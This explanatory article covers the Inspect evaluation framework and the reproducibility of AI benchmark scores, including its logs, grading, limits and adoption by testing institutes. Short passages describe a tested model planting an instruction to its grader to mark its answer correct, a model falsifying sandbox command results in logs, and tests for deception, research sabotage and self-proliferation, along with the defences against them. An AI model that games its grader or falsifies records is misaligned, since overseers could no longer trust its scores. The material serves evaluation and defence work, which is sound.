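# Shared open-source evaluation frameworks such as Inspect and the reproducibility of AI test results

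## What is a shared evaluation framework, and what does it mean to reproduce a result?

An evaluation framework is general-purpose software for testing AI models. It sends test questions to a model, collects the answers, scores them and keeps a record of the run. When many organisations write and run their tests in the same open-source framework, one of them can in principle rerun another's test and check whether it gets the same score. Inspect is one such framework. A British government body now called the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released it in 2024.

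Suppose a developer reports that its new model solved 20% of the tasks in a test of hacking skill, and argues from that figure that the model is safe to release. A government institute has to decide whether to rely on the figure, so it runs the test itself and gets 35%. The developer may have understated the danger, or the institute may have used a better prompt, allowed the model more attempts or graded partial solutions more leniently. The institute can't tell which from the percentages alone.

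Governments have started to write guidance for this situation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) on behalf of testing bodies from nine countries and the EU. It advises outside evaluators to use a common framework because this reduces bugs in their own code and makes results easier for others to repeat. It also advises them to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large gaps. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, but how to do so is less settled. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices for reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

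### Which part of a test decides what

The documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* uses a version of the Sally-Anne test as a small example. Psychologists use this test to see whether a person can track what others believe. In one item, roughly, Hannah and Noah are on the patio, and a sweater is in the bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The question is where Hannah will look for it, and the expected answer is "pantry".

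An item like this is called a sample. A set of samples and a rule for scoring the model's responses make an evaluation, and a named evaluation that many parties run is a benchmark. The dataset contains the questions and the right answers. The solver, as Inspect calls it, controls how the model gets to its answer. In the example, it tells the model to reason step by step, collects a reply, and then has the model criticise and revise it. The scorer decides whether the final text counts as correct. If the model writes "she'll go to the pantry, since she put it there", a scorer that accepts only the single word "pantry" marks it wrong, so the example uses a language model to grade answers. Changing the solver or the scorer can change the score even when the model stays the same.

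A hacking test needs more components because the task takes many steps. The model might have to break into a practice computer and find a hidden string of text. A scaffold supplies the prompts, tools and control loop that let the model run a command, read the output and choose its next step. The commands run inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that keeps the model from damaging anything outside it. The sandbox also determines which programs and network connections the model can use, so the same task may be harder in one tester's sandbox than in another's.

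The word "harness" is used in a wide and a narrow sense. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) uses it for everything around the model, including the rules for retrying a failed step and for stopping, and treats a benchmark score as the joint product of harness and model. *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, a study of 57 such tools by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), uses it for the framework software alone, with the benchmark as the "what" of a test and the harness as the "how". The wide sense is more useful for discussing reproducibility, because two testers can run the same framework and benchmark but use different scaffolds, limits or sandboxes.

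### Four things people call reproducing a result

Scientists disagree about what it means to "reproduce" or "replicate" a result. Under *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a notice from the ACM, the main society of computing researchers, a second team reproduces a result when it gets the same measurement using the original authors' materials, and replicates it when it does so using materials it built itself. The ACM had previously used the two words the other way round. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves "replicability" for studies that collect new data. If a team rewrites a benchmark's code but keeps its questions and gets the same result, it has replicated that result by the ACM's definition, but its work fits neither of the Academies' terms. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software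 Engineering* (2025), which tried to repeat published studies of commercial AI models, found that neither ACM term fitted because the models had changed and the published materials were incomplete.

It is easier to drop the labels and ask what a second party actually does. There are four possibilities, and they need different materials.

The cheapest way to reproduce a result is to rescore saved outputs. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026) defines this as applying a frozen evaluator to the stored messages, tool calls and outputs without running the model again. Rescoring requires the complete outputs, the version of the scoring code that produced the original score, and the grading model if there was one. A matching score shows that the published number follows from the recorded behaviour, but not that the model would behave that way again.

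Rescoring old records with newer grading code is a new measurement, and a reader who sees only the score can't tell that the code has changed. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, rescored public records from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, under several versions of its grading code. One release had changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Applying the new criteria to four older files flipped 77 of 800 results, some up and some down, and reversed the order of two models. In the telecom part of the benchmark, the newer code misread the type of four files, rebuilt the test environment without some of its tools, and reported scores 59 to 82 points lower as ordinary results, with no error message.

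A second party can also rerun the same code on the same model. It needs the task code, prompts, scaffold, sandbox and settings, as well as access to the same version of the model. The International Network tells evaluators to record the hosting provider too, because different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Even then, outputs vary from run to run, so the parties have to define what counts as agreement. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of agreement: output that is identical token for token, results that stay within a tolerance on each task, and averages that agree within a stated interval. It recommends the third for a research claim about a score.

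Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, ran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a framework built at Stanford University, and compared their results with HELM's official records item by item. This revealed causes of disagreement that comparing averages alone would not have shown. On a test of factual recall, about 92% of the item scores matched, as one would expect from random variation in the models' answers. On a reasoning test, the official records for one family of models contained only empty answers, all scored zero, while the local rerun produced real answers and low but non-zero scores. A third benchmark could not be compared because a change in how the data-processing software ordered its rows had made the same recipe pick different questions.

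A second party can also rebuild the test independently, writing its own code from a description and the original questions. This requires less material than a rerun but more judgement. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) compares the process to a game of telephone, in which each team that reimplements a benchmark loses some detail. The details can be small. For example, one popular science test has four options for every question except one, which has five. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, averaging over all questions gives a result several percentage points away from averaging over subjects, and papers often don't report which method was used. If a rebuilt test gives the same score, that is stronger evidence than a rerun, because the result no longer depends on one team's code. If it gives a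 different score, the error could be in either version.

Finally, people say "reproducible" when they mean that different models' scores are comparable, which is a separate property. When Google announced Gemini Ultra, it compared the model's MMLU score of 90.04% with the score OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. Mai and Liang (2024) point out in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that Google had used a more elaborate prompting method for its own model. With the ordinary method, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below the 86.4% OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. Someone with the right access might reproduce the 90.04% exactly, but it would still be the wrong number for that comparison. The International Network advises keeping scoring identical across models in every case, but letting prompts and settings differ when the aim is to find out the most each model can do, as it often is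 for dangerous capabilities. A prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its abilities, so comparability sometimes has to give way to elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to bring out what a model can do.

### From ad hoc scripts to common frameworks

According to Zhao and colleagues, early machine-learning evaluations ran on ad hoc scripts and were hard to repeat. Common benchmark suites such as GLUE, for language understanding, standardized the tasks, but each team still needed code to run them on its own model. EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, published the first version of its Language Model Evaluation Harness as *A framework for few-shot language model evaluation* (2021). "Few-shot" means that the prompt includes a few solved examples before the real question. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain the software, describe its purpose as running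 any benchmark on any model, with a sensible default for each task that users can change in a configuration file. A paper can then cite a task name and version number instead of giving a long description, and this became a de facto reporting standard.

Stanford's HELM followed in November 2022 and was more prescriptive. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) chose 16 core test scenarios and found that prominent models had been tested on only 17.9% of them on average. The original papers for two well-known models had no datasets in common. The researchers tested 30 models on the same scenarios with the same prompts, raising the coverage to 96.0%, and published every raw prompt and output. They also found that details of few-shot prompting could move a model's accuracy on the same scenario from 30% to 80%.

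By 2023, two respected open frameworks each contained an implementation of MMLU, and the benchmark's creators at Berkeley had released a third.

### The MMLU scores of 2023

That year Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, was running a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used EleutherAI's framework. Users noticed that LLaMA, the leading model on it, had a much lower MMLU score there than in the paper from Meta that introduced it. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports what happened when the company ran eight open models through all three implementations:

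| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.470 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| RedPajama-INCITE 7B | 0.269 | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

LLaMA 65B lost about 15 percentage points under EleutherAI's code. The 30% difference given in the post is relative to the lower score. Falcon 40B ranked first under EleutherAI's code but third under the other two. The three weakest models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing under the original code and higher under EleutherAI's, so EleutherAI's version wasn't simply harsher.

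Hugging Face named two causes. The first was that the prompts differed slightly. EleutherAI's left out an opening line that gave the subject and added the word "Choices" before the options. The second, larger difference was in how each program got an answer from the model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The original code chose the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D, so a model could score a point even if it would have written something else. HELM took what the model would actually write and required it to be the right letter. EleutherAI's code compared the probabilities of the whole answers, letter and text together. The post did not test the two causes separately, but HELM and the original code, which both score only the letter, agreed to within 2.4 points on every model, so the scoring of full answers seems the likelier cause.

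The three programs were running different tests under the same name, though none had crashed or obviously misread the exam. While Hugging Face was writing its post, volunteers changed EleutherAI's implementation to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning the whole leaderboard.

### What has changed since

That repair settled one discrepancy, but scores were still sensitive to prompt style. Biderman and colleagues showed this a year later by varying only the prompt style within their own framework. On a set of hard science questions, listing lettered options raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 72.4% and lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%. A common framework lets everybody use the same style, but somebody still has to choose it, and the choice favours some models over others.

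In May 2024, Mai and Liang checked developers' own MMLU figures by running 25 models through HELM. Many scores were close to the reported ones, and all five Llama models scored within 0.6 points of Meta's figures. The eight closed models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all scored 1.4 to 5.0 points lower than their developers had claimed. These gaps do not prove that the developers inflated their scores, because some had tested internal snapshots that outsiders could not use, and HELM's standard prompts had to be changed to get answers in the expected format from the Claude models. But few developers had published their prompts in enough detail for anyone to determine the cause, and most did not report using an open framework.

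The leaderboard's second version, which started in June 2024, replaced MMLU with a harder successor, MMLU-Pro, and ran on a public copy of EleutherAI's code. It had stopped taking submissions by March 2025, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), and Hugging Face now lists the project as archived, after evaluating more than 11,000 models. Both LLaMA 65B scores still circulate. Batzner and colleagues cite them as a reason for their public database of evaluation results, which keeps conflicting scores side by side with whatever is known about how each arose. But 98% of its entries don't say which service or software ran the model.

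The UK's AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, released Inspect under an open-source licence on 10 May 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) presented it as the first safety-testing platform from a state-backed body to go into wider use, intended to give start-ups, academics, AI developers and governments around the world a consistent approach to safety evaluations. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, spoke of "a shared, accessible approach to evaluations". Later that year, the institute added a public collection of ready-made benchmarks for Inspect. Allaire wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that it did so because organisations had been building the same benchmarks separately and in private, with duplicated work and little peer review.

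## How does Inspect run an evaluation, and what does it record?

Inspect is a Python package that the UK AI Security Institute develops with Meridian Labs. An evaluator writes a short file describing a test, types a command that names the file and a model, and gets back a score and a log. The file and command leave many of the choices that affect the score to Inspect or the model's provider. Anyone rerunning the test has to find out what those choices were.

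### A question-answering test, line by line

The institute's introductory example uses SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The evaluator starts it with `inspect eval simpleqa.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna`. The last part names a provider, OpenAI, and one of its models. Inspect has built-in support for more than 20 providers, so the evaluator can give the same questions to a Claude or Gemini model by changing only that part. Inspect can also run downloaded models on the evaluator's own hardware.

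The file defines one task, which joins a dataset, a solver and a scorer. It begins with the label `@task`, which lets the command find the test by name. The dataset line loads a table of questions from Hugging Face, and the lines after it make the "problem" column the input for the model and the "answer" column the target. The solver is `generate()`, which sends each question to the model and collects the reply. The scorer is `model_graded_qa()`, which has a language model compare each reply with the target.

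The dataset line names an online repository but gives no version. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.dataset*, the loading function has a `revision` setting for the version, but it is empty by default. If the repository's owner corrects some of the answers, a tester who downloads the dataset next month will get the corrected answers under the same name.

The file also sets no temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, so the provider's default applies. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Options*, the default maximum length of a reply depends on the model, and the default amount of reasoning depends on both the model and the provider. Two models can therefore run under quite different settings when the user specifies none.

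### The tested model may grade itself

The SimpleQA file doesn't name a grading model either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading* gives the order in which Inspect looks for one. Inspect first uses any model the task's author has written into the scorer. If there is none, it uses the model the evaluator has assigned to the "grader" role. If neither exists, the model under test grades its own answers.

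In the example, then, GPT-6 Luna grades its own answers. If the evaluator switches to a Claude model, that model grades its own answers too. One model might score higher because it answers more questions correctly or because it grades more leniently, and the evaluator can't tell which from the two percentages. Adding `--model-role grader=google/gemini-2.5-pro` to both commands gives both models the same grader. A task's author can also make Inspect stop with an error if the evaluator hasn't assigned a grader.

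The same grader can still give different grades to the same answer. By default it uses its provider's settings, often a temperature of about 1 and no fixed seed, so borderline answers may pass in one run and fail in the next. The institute recommends setting the temperature to 0 where the model allows it and grading several epochs to see how much the grades vary. Inspect drops the temperature setting when an OpenAI model is reasoning, which GPT-6 Luna does by default, so the institute's example of a reproducible grader turns reasoning off.

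Inspect also has to stop the tested model from influencing its own grade. A model could write a fake end to its answer, followed by an instruction to mark it correct. Inspect's default grading prompt surrounds each part with markers that carry a random code, which Inspect generates only after the model has answered, so text without the code can't pass as a marker. But every grading request gets a new code, so no two prompts are identical, and the institute warns that rescoring a saved log may not reproduce the original grades exactly. I think the protection is worth this loss of reproducibility when testing models that might cheat, though the protection matters less for a plain factual quiz.

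### A hacking test

The institute's second example is a capture-the-flag test, a hacking task in which the model looks for a hidden string called the flag. The example replaces `generate()` with `react()`, a scaffold that comes with Inspect. It supplies a short prompt and two tools, a command shell and a to-do list, and allows three submissions. The scorer, `includes()`, passes an answer if the flag appears anywhere in it. The last line, `sandbox="docker"`, makes Inspect use a Docker container as the sandbox, set up from a configuration file stored beside the task.

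A tester who allows one submission instead of three is running a harder test. The sandbox can also differ between testers who use the same configuration file. If the file installs the newest release of a program, containers built a month apart can have different versions of it. Inspect also cuts tool output at 16 kilobytes by default, so a model that prints a long file may not see the part containing the flag.

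Agents can run for a very long time, so most agent tests set limits. A fuller version of the example stops each sample at 30 messages, including the opening prompts and the result of every tool call. An agent that starts with two messages and calls one tool at a time therefore gets about 14 turns, where a turn is one call to the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits* describes separate limits on turns, tokens, time and cost. A sample that reaches a limit still gets a score, nearly always "incorrect".

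Limits with similar names can allow very different amounts of work. Inspect's token limit normally counts everything the model reads and writes. An agent rereads the whole conversation at each turn, so a long task can use up 500,000 tokens while the model writes fairly little. If the evaluator counts only output tokens, the same number allows a much longer attempt. A model on a slow server also gets less done within a 15-minute time limit. To avoid this, Inspect has a "working limit", which excludes time spent waiting for the provider or for other shared resources. However, it can undercount working time, and the institute advises setting an ordinary time limit alongside it.

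### Settings outside the task file

An evaluator can change a test without editing the task file. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Task Configuration*, a setting can come from the task file, from a function called `task_with()` that adapts someone else's task, from environment variables, or from the command line. The command line overrides all the others, and environment variables override the task file and `task_with()`.

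Environment variables are the easiest to overlook. Inspect reads them from a file called `.env` in the current folder or, if there is none, searches the parent folders. So two colleagues can run the same command in different folders and test at different temperatures without noticing.

The evaluator can also replace the solver from the command line, and so run a public benchmark with a private scaffold. The new solver replaces the old one entirely, but any task setup steps still run. Replacing the scorer or dataset in a live run requires `task_with()`.

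`--sample-shuffle 42` shuffles the samples into a repeatable order, using 42 as the seed (the starting number for the shuffling). UK AI Security Institute examples also include the flag without a number, which shuffles the samples without a set seed. The order matters most when the tester runs only part of a benchmark. Task authors can also shuffle the options in multiple-choice questions, with or without a seed.

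A seed for shuffling doesn't affect how the model writes its answers. Controlling the randomness in those answers requires a separate model seed, which Inspect's options list only for OpenAI, Google, Groq, Mistral, Hugging Face and vLLM, leaving out Anthropic. Even for OpenAI, the interface that Inspect uses by default for GPT-5 and later models doesn't accept a seed. Testers therefore can't fix the randomness this way for many of the models that institutes most want to test, and have to repeat the samples instead.

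Inspect runs each sample once unless the task or the evaluator sets more epochs. With several epochs, somebody also has to choose how to combine the scores. If a model solves a sample in one epoch out of three, the mean gives it a score of 0.33 and the maximum gives it 1. Both methods are legitimate, but readers can't tell which was used if the report gives only the number of epochs.

Errors also affect the score. By default, an error in one sample stops the whole evaluation. If the evaluator sets Inspect to continue, it leaves samples with errors out of the score. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four samples: one right answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error, and one reply from the grader that Inspect couldn't interpret. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, since only the first two samples count. If the evaluator treated the other two as failures,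 the accuracy would be 0.25. A sample that reaches its message limit normally counts as a failure.

### Running Claude Code and Codex CLI inside Inspect

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI let a model edit files and run commands. Each is a different scaffold from `react()`. Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE* makes both available as ordinary Inspect solvers. To run the capture-the-flag test with Claude Code, the evaluator adds `--solver inspect_swe/claude_code` to the command (Meridian Labs, *Claude Code*).

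The UK AI Security Institute's *Agent Bridge* explains how Inspect runs Claude Code. Claude Code normally sends its requests to Anthropic's servers. Under Inspect, it runs inside a sandbox and sends them to a small relay program there, which passes them to Inspect outside the sandbox. Inspect sends each request to the model under test, records the exchange and returns the reply. Claude Code then carries out any commands itself, inside the sandbox. The secret key for the model stays outside. Because the relay accepts requests in the formats of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, an evaluator can pair one company's agent with another company's model.

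A developer can therefore, in principle, report a score from its own scaffold, and outsiders can use that scaffold to check it. But the agent doesn't run exactly as it would outside Inspect. By default, Inspect drops the agent's settings for temperature, maximum length and reasoning effort, because they may have been chosen for a different model. Inspect keeps the agent's system prompt, tools and seed. An evaluator who wants the agent's own settings has to turn on `forward_generation_config`, and even then any settings on the Inspect model take precedence.

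Claude Code also makes background calls to a smaller model. Inspect sends these to the model under test unless the evaluator configures it otherwise, so a run meant to imitate the commercial product may use a stronger model for minor jobs than the product does. Tools that run on the provider's servers, such as web search, may also differ. The relay blocks them unless the evaluation enables them, though most agents in Inspect SWE enable web search by default.

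By default, Inspect SWE downloads the current stable version of the Codex CLI agent, according to Meridian Labs' *Codex CLI*, so someone who repeats the command after an update may get different prompts and tools. The evaluator can choose a particular version, and a developer who wants others to check its score should report which one it used.

Inspect provides a less reliable record of an outside agent such as Claude Code than of its native `react()` agent. It records all of Claude Code's requests to the model, but it doesn't run or check the commands that Claude Code carries out in the sandbox. Claude Code includes the results of those commands in its next request, and a model that had taken control of the sandbox could falsify them. The institute therefore recommends a native agent such as `react()` to anyone who needs a reliable record of tool calls. Such falsification is unlikely in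 an ordinary coding benchmark, but in a hacking test of a model without safeguards, the risk is a real reason to prefer a native agent, even though it's less realistic.

### What the log contains

Inspect writes a log for every task it runs, including those that fail. By default, it saves the log in a folder called `logs`, in a compressed format about an eighth the size of plain text, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*. The field names below come from the institute's *inspect_ai.log*.

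The `status` field shows whether the run succeeded, failed, was cancelled or was still in progress. A reader should check it first, since an interrupted run can also leave scored samples behind.

Most of the information needed for a rerun is in the `eval` field. It contains the task's name and `task_version`, a number that helps only if the benchmark's maintainers change it when they change the test. `task_args` includes the default arguments, while `task_args_passed` contains only those the evaluator supplied. Other fields record the model, its generation settings, its provider's web address if the evaluator changed it, and any grader assigned as a role. The `dataset` field gives the data's name and location, the sample identifiers and whether the samples were shuffled. The `config` field contains the epochs, limits and rules for handling errors.

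The `packages` field records software versions. It might list only Inspect's own version number, but even that is useful because Inspect changes quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* lists eleven releases between 6 and 31 October 2026. One stopped two scorers from awarding full marks when the target answer was effectively empty. Another changed the order of text and images in some prompts, and the institute warned that rerunning affected tests might produce different scores. Someone who installs the newest version before checking an old score could mistake a difference caused by the update for a change in the model.

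The `revision` field identifies the source code by its commit, a label that the version-control program Git gives to each saved state of a project. Its `dirty` entry is true if the folder contained changes or new files that nobody had saved to Git. In that case, the commit may not match the code that ran, and a developer who publishes it in good faith could leave out the edit that produced the score.

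The `plan` field lists the solvers and their parameters, and `results` contains the scores and how many samples Inspect scored and how many it couldn't. The `stats` field contains the start and finish times and the number of tokens each model used. If the evaluator changes a limit while the test is running, `config_updates` records the change and who made it.

The longest part of the log is `samples`. For each attempt at each question, it contains the input, the target, the conversation, the final output, the score and any limit that stopped the attempt. It also records when a different model answered instead. Evaluators who test Claude models can name a fallback model for requests that the safety filter blocks, and without this entry a reader might credit one model with another's answers.

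Each sample also has a list of events, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.event*. A model event holds the messages and tools that Inspect sent, the settings for that call, the reply and the number of retries. A tool event holds the tool's arguments and result, with a note if Inspect shortened the result. Sandbox events record the commands that ran, but keep only 100 lines of output from each. An investigator can usually reconstruct what the model was told at each step from these events, which is much more than a published score or a description of the prompt would allow.

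By default, Inspect saves the raw request and response exchanged with the provider only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. These are enough to check that the settings reached the provider in the intended form. An evaluator can save them for every call with `--log-model-api`, which takes more storage. An evaluator can also leave the samples out of the log with `--no-log-samples`, but this makes rescoring impossible.

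The log can also contain the identifiers that providers assign to requests and responses. Since version 0.3.277, released on 6 October 2026, Inspect has recorded these even when it doesn't save the raw calls. It records request identifiers only for OpenAI and compatible services, Anthropic, Groq, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock, and not for batched requests. An evaluator can use these identifiers to ask a provider about a particular call, for instance if a reply seems to have come from the wrong model. Only the provider can look them up, so outsiders need its cooperation to use them.

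The institute found and fixed two recording faults in Inspect in October 2026. Before version 0.3.284, the inputs and outputs in a log could change if an agent later edited a message, so the log might not show what the model had received. Version 0.3.286 fixed a flaw that had let an agent's commands bypass the recording of the transcript. Logs written with earlier versions are still in circulation, which is another reason to check the version number before relying on a transcript.

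### Reruns, retries and edits

A second tester can use an evaluation's log to set up a new run. The command `inspect log export-config` produces a file with the task, model, solver, limits and other settings, and `inspect eval --run-config` starts a new run from it. This saves the tester from copying dozens of settings by hand, but the tester still needs access to the task and the data because the file refers to them by name.

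If a network failure stops an evaluation halfway, `inspect eval-retry` creates a new log, keeps the samples that had finished and runs the rest. It matches old samples to new ones by their identifiers, which can go wrong if the task shuffles its data without giving each sample a fixed identifier. Inspect detects its own shuffling function and refuses to reuse samples in that case, but it can't detect other shuffling methods. Because a retry reuses finished answers, it can't show whether the model would give them again.

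Retrying a log from somebody else is also risky. A retry runs the task file, scorers and solver named in the log, and for some tasks it fetches these from an online repository. It also connects to the model address recorded in the log. A malicious log could point to any code or server its author chose, so the UK AI Security Institute tells users to retry only logs they trust. The institute's *inspect score* gives the same warning about rescoring, where it matters more because rescoring is otherwise the least demanding way to check a result. An outside evaluator who receives logs from a developer would do better to set up the task code independently and rescore on a machine with nothing valuable on it.

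Reading a log has been safer since version 0.3.286, because Inspect no longer loads the files that a log names when a user edits scores or recalculates averages, unless the user allows it.

People sometimes have good reasons to change a score after a run, such as a bug in the grader. Inspect's `edit_score()` function replaces the value, recalculates the averages and keeps the original in a history. Each edit's record includes the time, the author and an optional reason. A similar function records changes to labels and notes. Evaluators can also mark individual samples as invalid, which flags the whole log.

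This history helps prevent confusion, but it doesn't stop someone from falsifying a log. The person editing a score can enter any name as the author. Python users can also change a log directly and save it without calling `edit_score()`, which leaves no history. The UK AI Security Institute warns that whoever wrote a log controls every field in it. An institute that wants to use a developer's log as evidence therefore needs some other reason to believe it is genuine.

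### What a second tester gets from a log

Even an accurate and complete log leaves gaps, some easier to close than others. For example, a task author can often specify the exact version of a dataset. Meridian Labs' *Datasets* describes a package that runs agent benchmarks from a registry called Harbor. The package's default version is "latest", but users can specify an exact one. Nobody outside the provider can fix the version of a model that runs on the provider's own servers. The table assumes default logging and a run that finished.

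| Part of the run | Status in the log | What this means for a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Limits, epochs and task arguments | Fixed | The tester can export and reuse them |
| Temperature and other generation settings | Fixed if the evaluator set them | Otherwise the provider's defaults apply, and these may change |
| Questions, target answers and model outputs | Fixed | The tester can read and rescore them even if the online dataset changes |
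| Inspect's version | Fixed | The tester can install the same release |
| Remote dataset | Named | A new run may load different contents unless the task specifies a version |
| Task and scorer code | Named, usually with a Git commit | The tester needs access to the code, and unsaved edits may be missing |
| Sandbox | Named, by type and configuration file | The tester needs the file and the same software inside the container |
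| Outside agent, such as Codex CLI | Named, with its options | The tester may get a newer version unless the evaluator chose one |
| Model | Named, by provider and identifier | The same identifier may later lead to a different model |
| Model weights | Absent | The tester depends on the provider, or on a public download |
| Serving software and hardware | Absent | Outputs may vary for reasons the log can't show |
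| Changes on the provider's side, such as new filters | Absent | Only the provider can confirm them |

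## Who uses common tools, and who maintains them?

An Inspect log is most useful to someone who already works in Inspect. A tester who uses other software can read the log, but has to rewrite the test to run it again. So the value of a common framework depends on how many organisations adopt it and whether anyone maintains it.

### Government institutes

UK AISI runs many of its tests of the most advanced models in Inspect. Its June 2026 announcement, *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, adds that other government institutions have adopted the software, but doesn't name them.

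The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, uses Inspect. According to its July 2026 report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, CAISI tested this Chinese model with downloadable weights on agent tasks using Inspect's built-in `react()` scaffold, with a limit of a million tokens on two benchmarks and 500,000 on a third. CAISI counts tokens by its own formula, in which a token the model writes counts in full, while a token it reads counts for a quarter the first time and 2% each time after that. Another tester who copied the million-token figure into Inspect's ordinary limit would give the model a much smaller budget.

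CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, another Chinese model, with the same scaffold and limits, which removes two common reasons to doubt a comparison between the two models.

CAISI still has to port some tests to Inspect. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. CAISI rewrote it in Inspect and adjusted the built-in agent to closely match the official version. For FrontierScience, a set of hard science problems from OpenAI, CAISI could use an existing Inspect version. Some of CAISI's other benchmarks are private, so outsiders can copy the scaffold and limits it uses for them but not the questions.

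The institutes also share code through Inspect Evals, the public collection of benchmarks. In September 2025 Arcadia Impact, the organisation then running the collection, named AISI, CAISI, METR and the research institute RAND as users. It quoted an AISI researcher as saying that CAISI had based its version of the hacking benchmark Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals. Some users run these benchmarks to check that a new model is set up correctly before the real tests, or to make sense of a strange result. For those purposes a benchmark can be old and widely known, as long as everyone runs the same version.

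### Why Apollo Research gave up its own framework

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, measured how its results changed when it switched to Inspect. In AISI's announcement, Mischa Spiegelmock, a member of METR's technical staff, calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. METR has built an open-source platform on top of Inspect for running tests in the cloud, and it contributes code to Inspect.

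In November 2024, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, decided to drop its own small framework and build all its new tests in Inspect. It had developed that framework over the previous year and run tens of thousands of samples with it, and it tried Inspect for three months before deciding. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives the arguments for and against the switch.

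Apollo had several reasons to keep its own framework. Switching to Inspect would mean losing control over basic design decisions. For instance, Apollo's framework prioritized type safety, meaning automatic checks that each piece of code receives the kind of data it expects, and Inspect did not. Apollo thought such differences could, at worst, block its work or slow it down badly. A framework for everybody might also be more complicated and harder to debug than one built for Apollo's needs. New features would take longer because Apollo would have to coordinate with outside maintainers, who might have other priorities. Moving its existing tests could take weeks and would introduce bugs.

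Every evaluation group was solving the same problems, such as running tasks at scale and keeping agents inside secure sandboxes, and Apollo thought the groups would solve them better together. It believed in open-source tools generally, and speculated that teams with a common framework would find it easier to discuss methods and compare code. Apollo had also found it "quite painful" to port its tests into the framework each partner knew best, and it hoped the field would settle on Inspect as the default format for sharing tests.

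Apollo ran into various problems during the trial but concluded that Inspect could handle its existing tests at scale. Inspect also had tools that Apollo's framework lacked, including one for web browsing. Apollo favored Inspect in large part because of its developers, led by JJ Allaire, who was then at AISI. They often answered complex questions within minutes or hours and added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. Apollo expected them to maintain the software for at least a few years.

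Apollo also switched because it expected Inspect to add features that would have taken Apollo months to build itself, such as secure agent sandboxes and tools for tests that look inside a model. In its 2026 announcement, AISI cites the same features as a reason for the switch, but doesn't mention that Apollo was describing future additions.

Most of these arguments are about saving work. Apollo did not claim that its scores would become easier to reproduce, although a partner who can run a test without porting it can more easily check the result. UK AISI does make that argument for Inspect Cyber, a package for writing hacking tests, saying that the lack of a standard set-up makes results hard to reproduce and verify.

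### What AI developers use

Anthropic runs part of its published safety testing in Petri, a shared tool that came out of its fellowship programme. Petri tests for behaviour such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests. One model, the auditor, plays out a scenario with the model under test, and another, the judge, scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI uses Petri as a major part of its testing of whether models will sabotage AI research. Petri is built on Inspect, according to The Rundown AI's *Petri at a glance*.

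A developer and a government institute both use Petri, but they don't necessarily run the same test, because the auditor generates much of the scenario during the test. A second tester would need the same starting instructions, auditor and judge, and would still get different conversations. Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish, which makes tests more realistic by using the model's real system prompt and scaffold. If the developer hasn't published these, the tests are harder for outsiders to repeat.

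Anthropic has handed Petri to Meridian Labs, which it describes as an AI evaluation non-profit, so that people at other companies would see Petri's results as neutral. Anthropic had already used the tool in a collaboration with OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

Other developers' public link to Inspect is often a benchmark that outsiders can run in it. UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* lists ten Google DeepMind tasks on self-proliferation, a model's ability to spread and support itself without human help. The tasks include setting up an email account, installing a model and operating a digital wallet. Inspect's example of a hacking test with a 30-message limit is a shortened version of another Google DeepMind test in the collection. UK AISI's larger catalogue, *Evals*, includes OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance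 programming jobs, and Meta's MLGym-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

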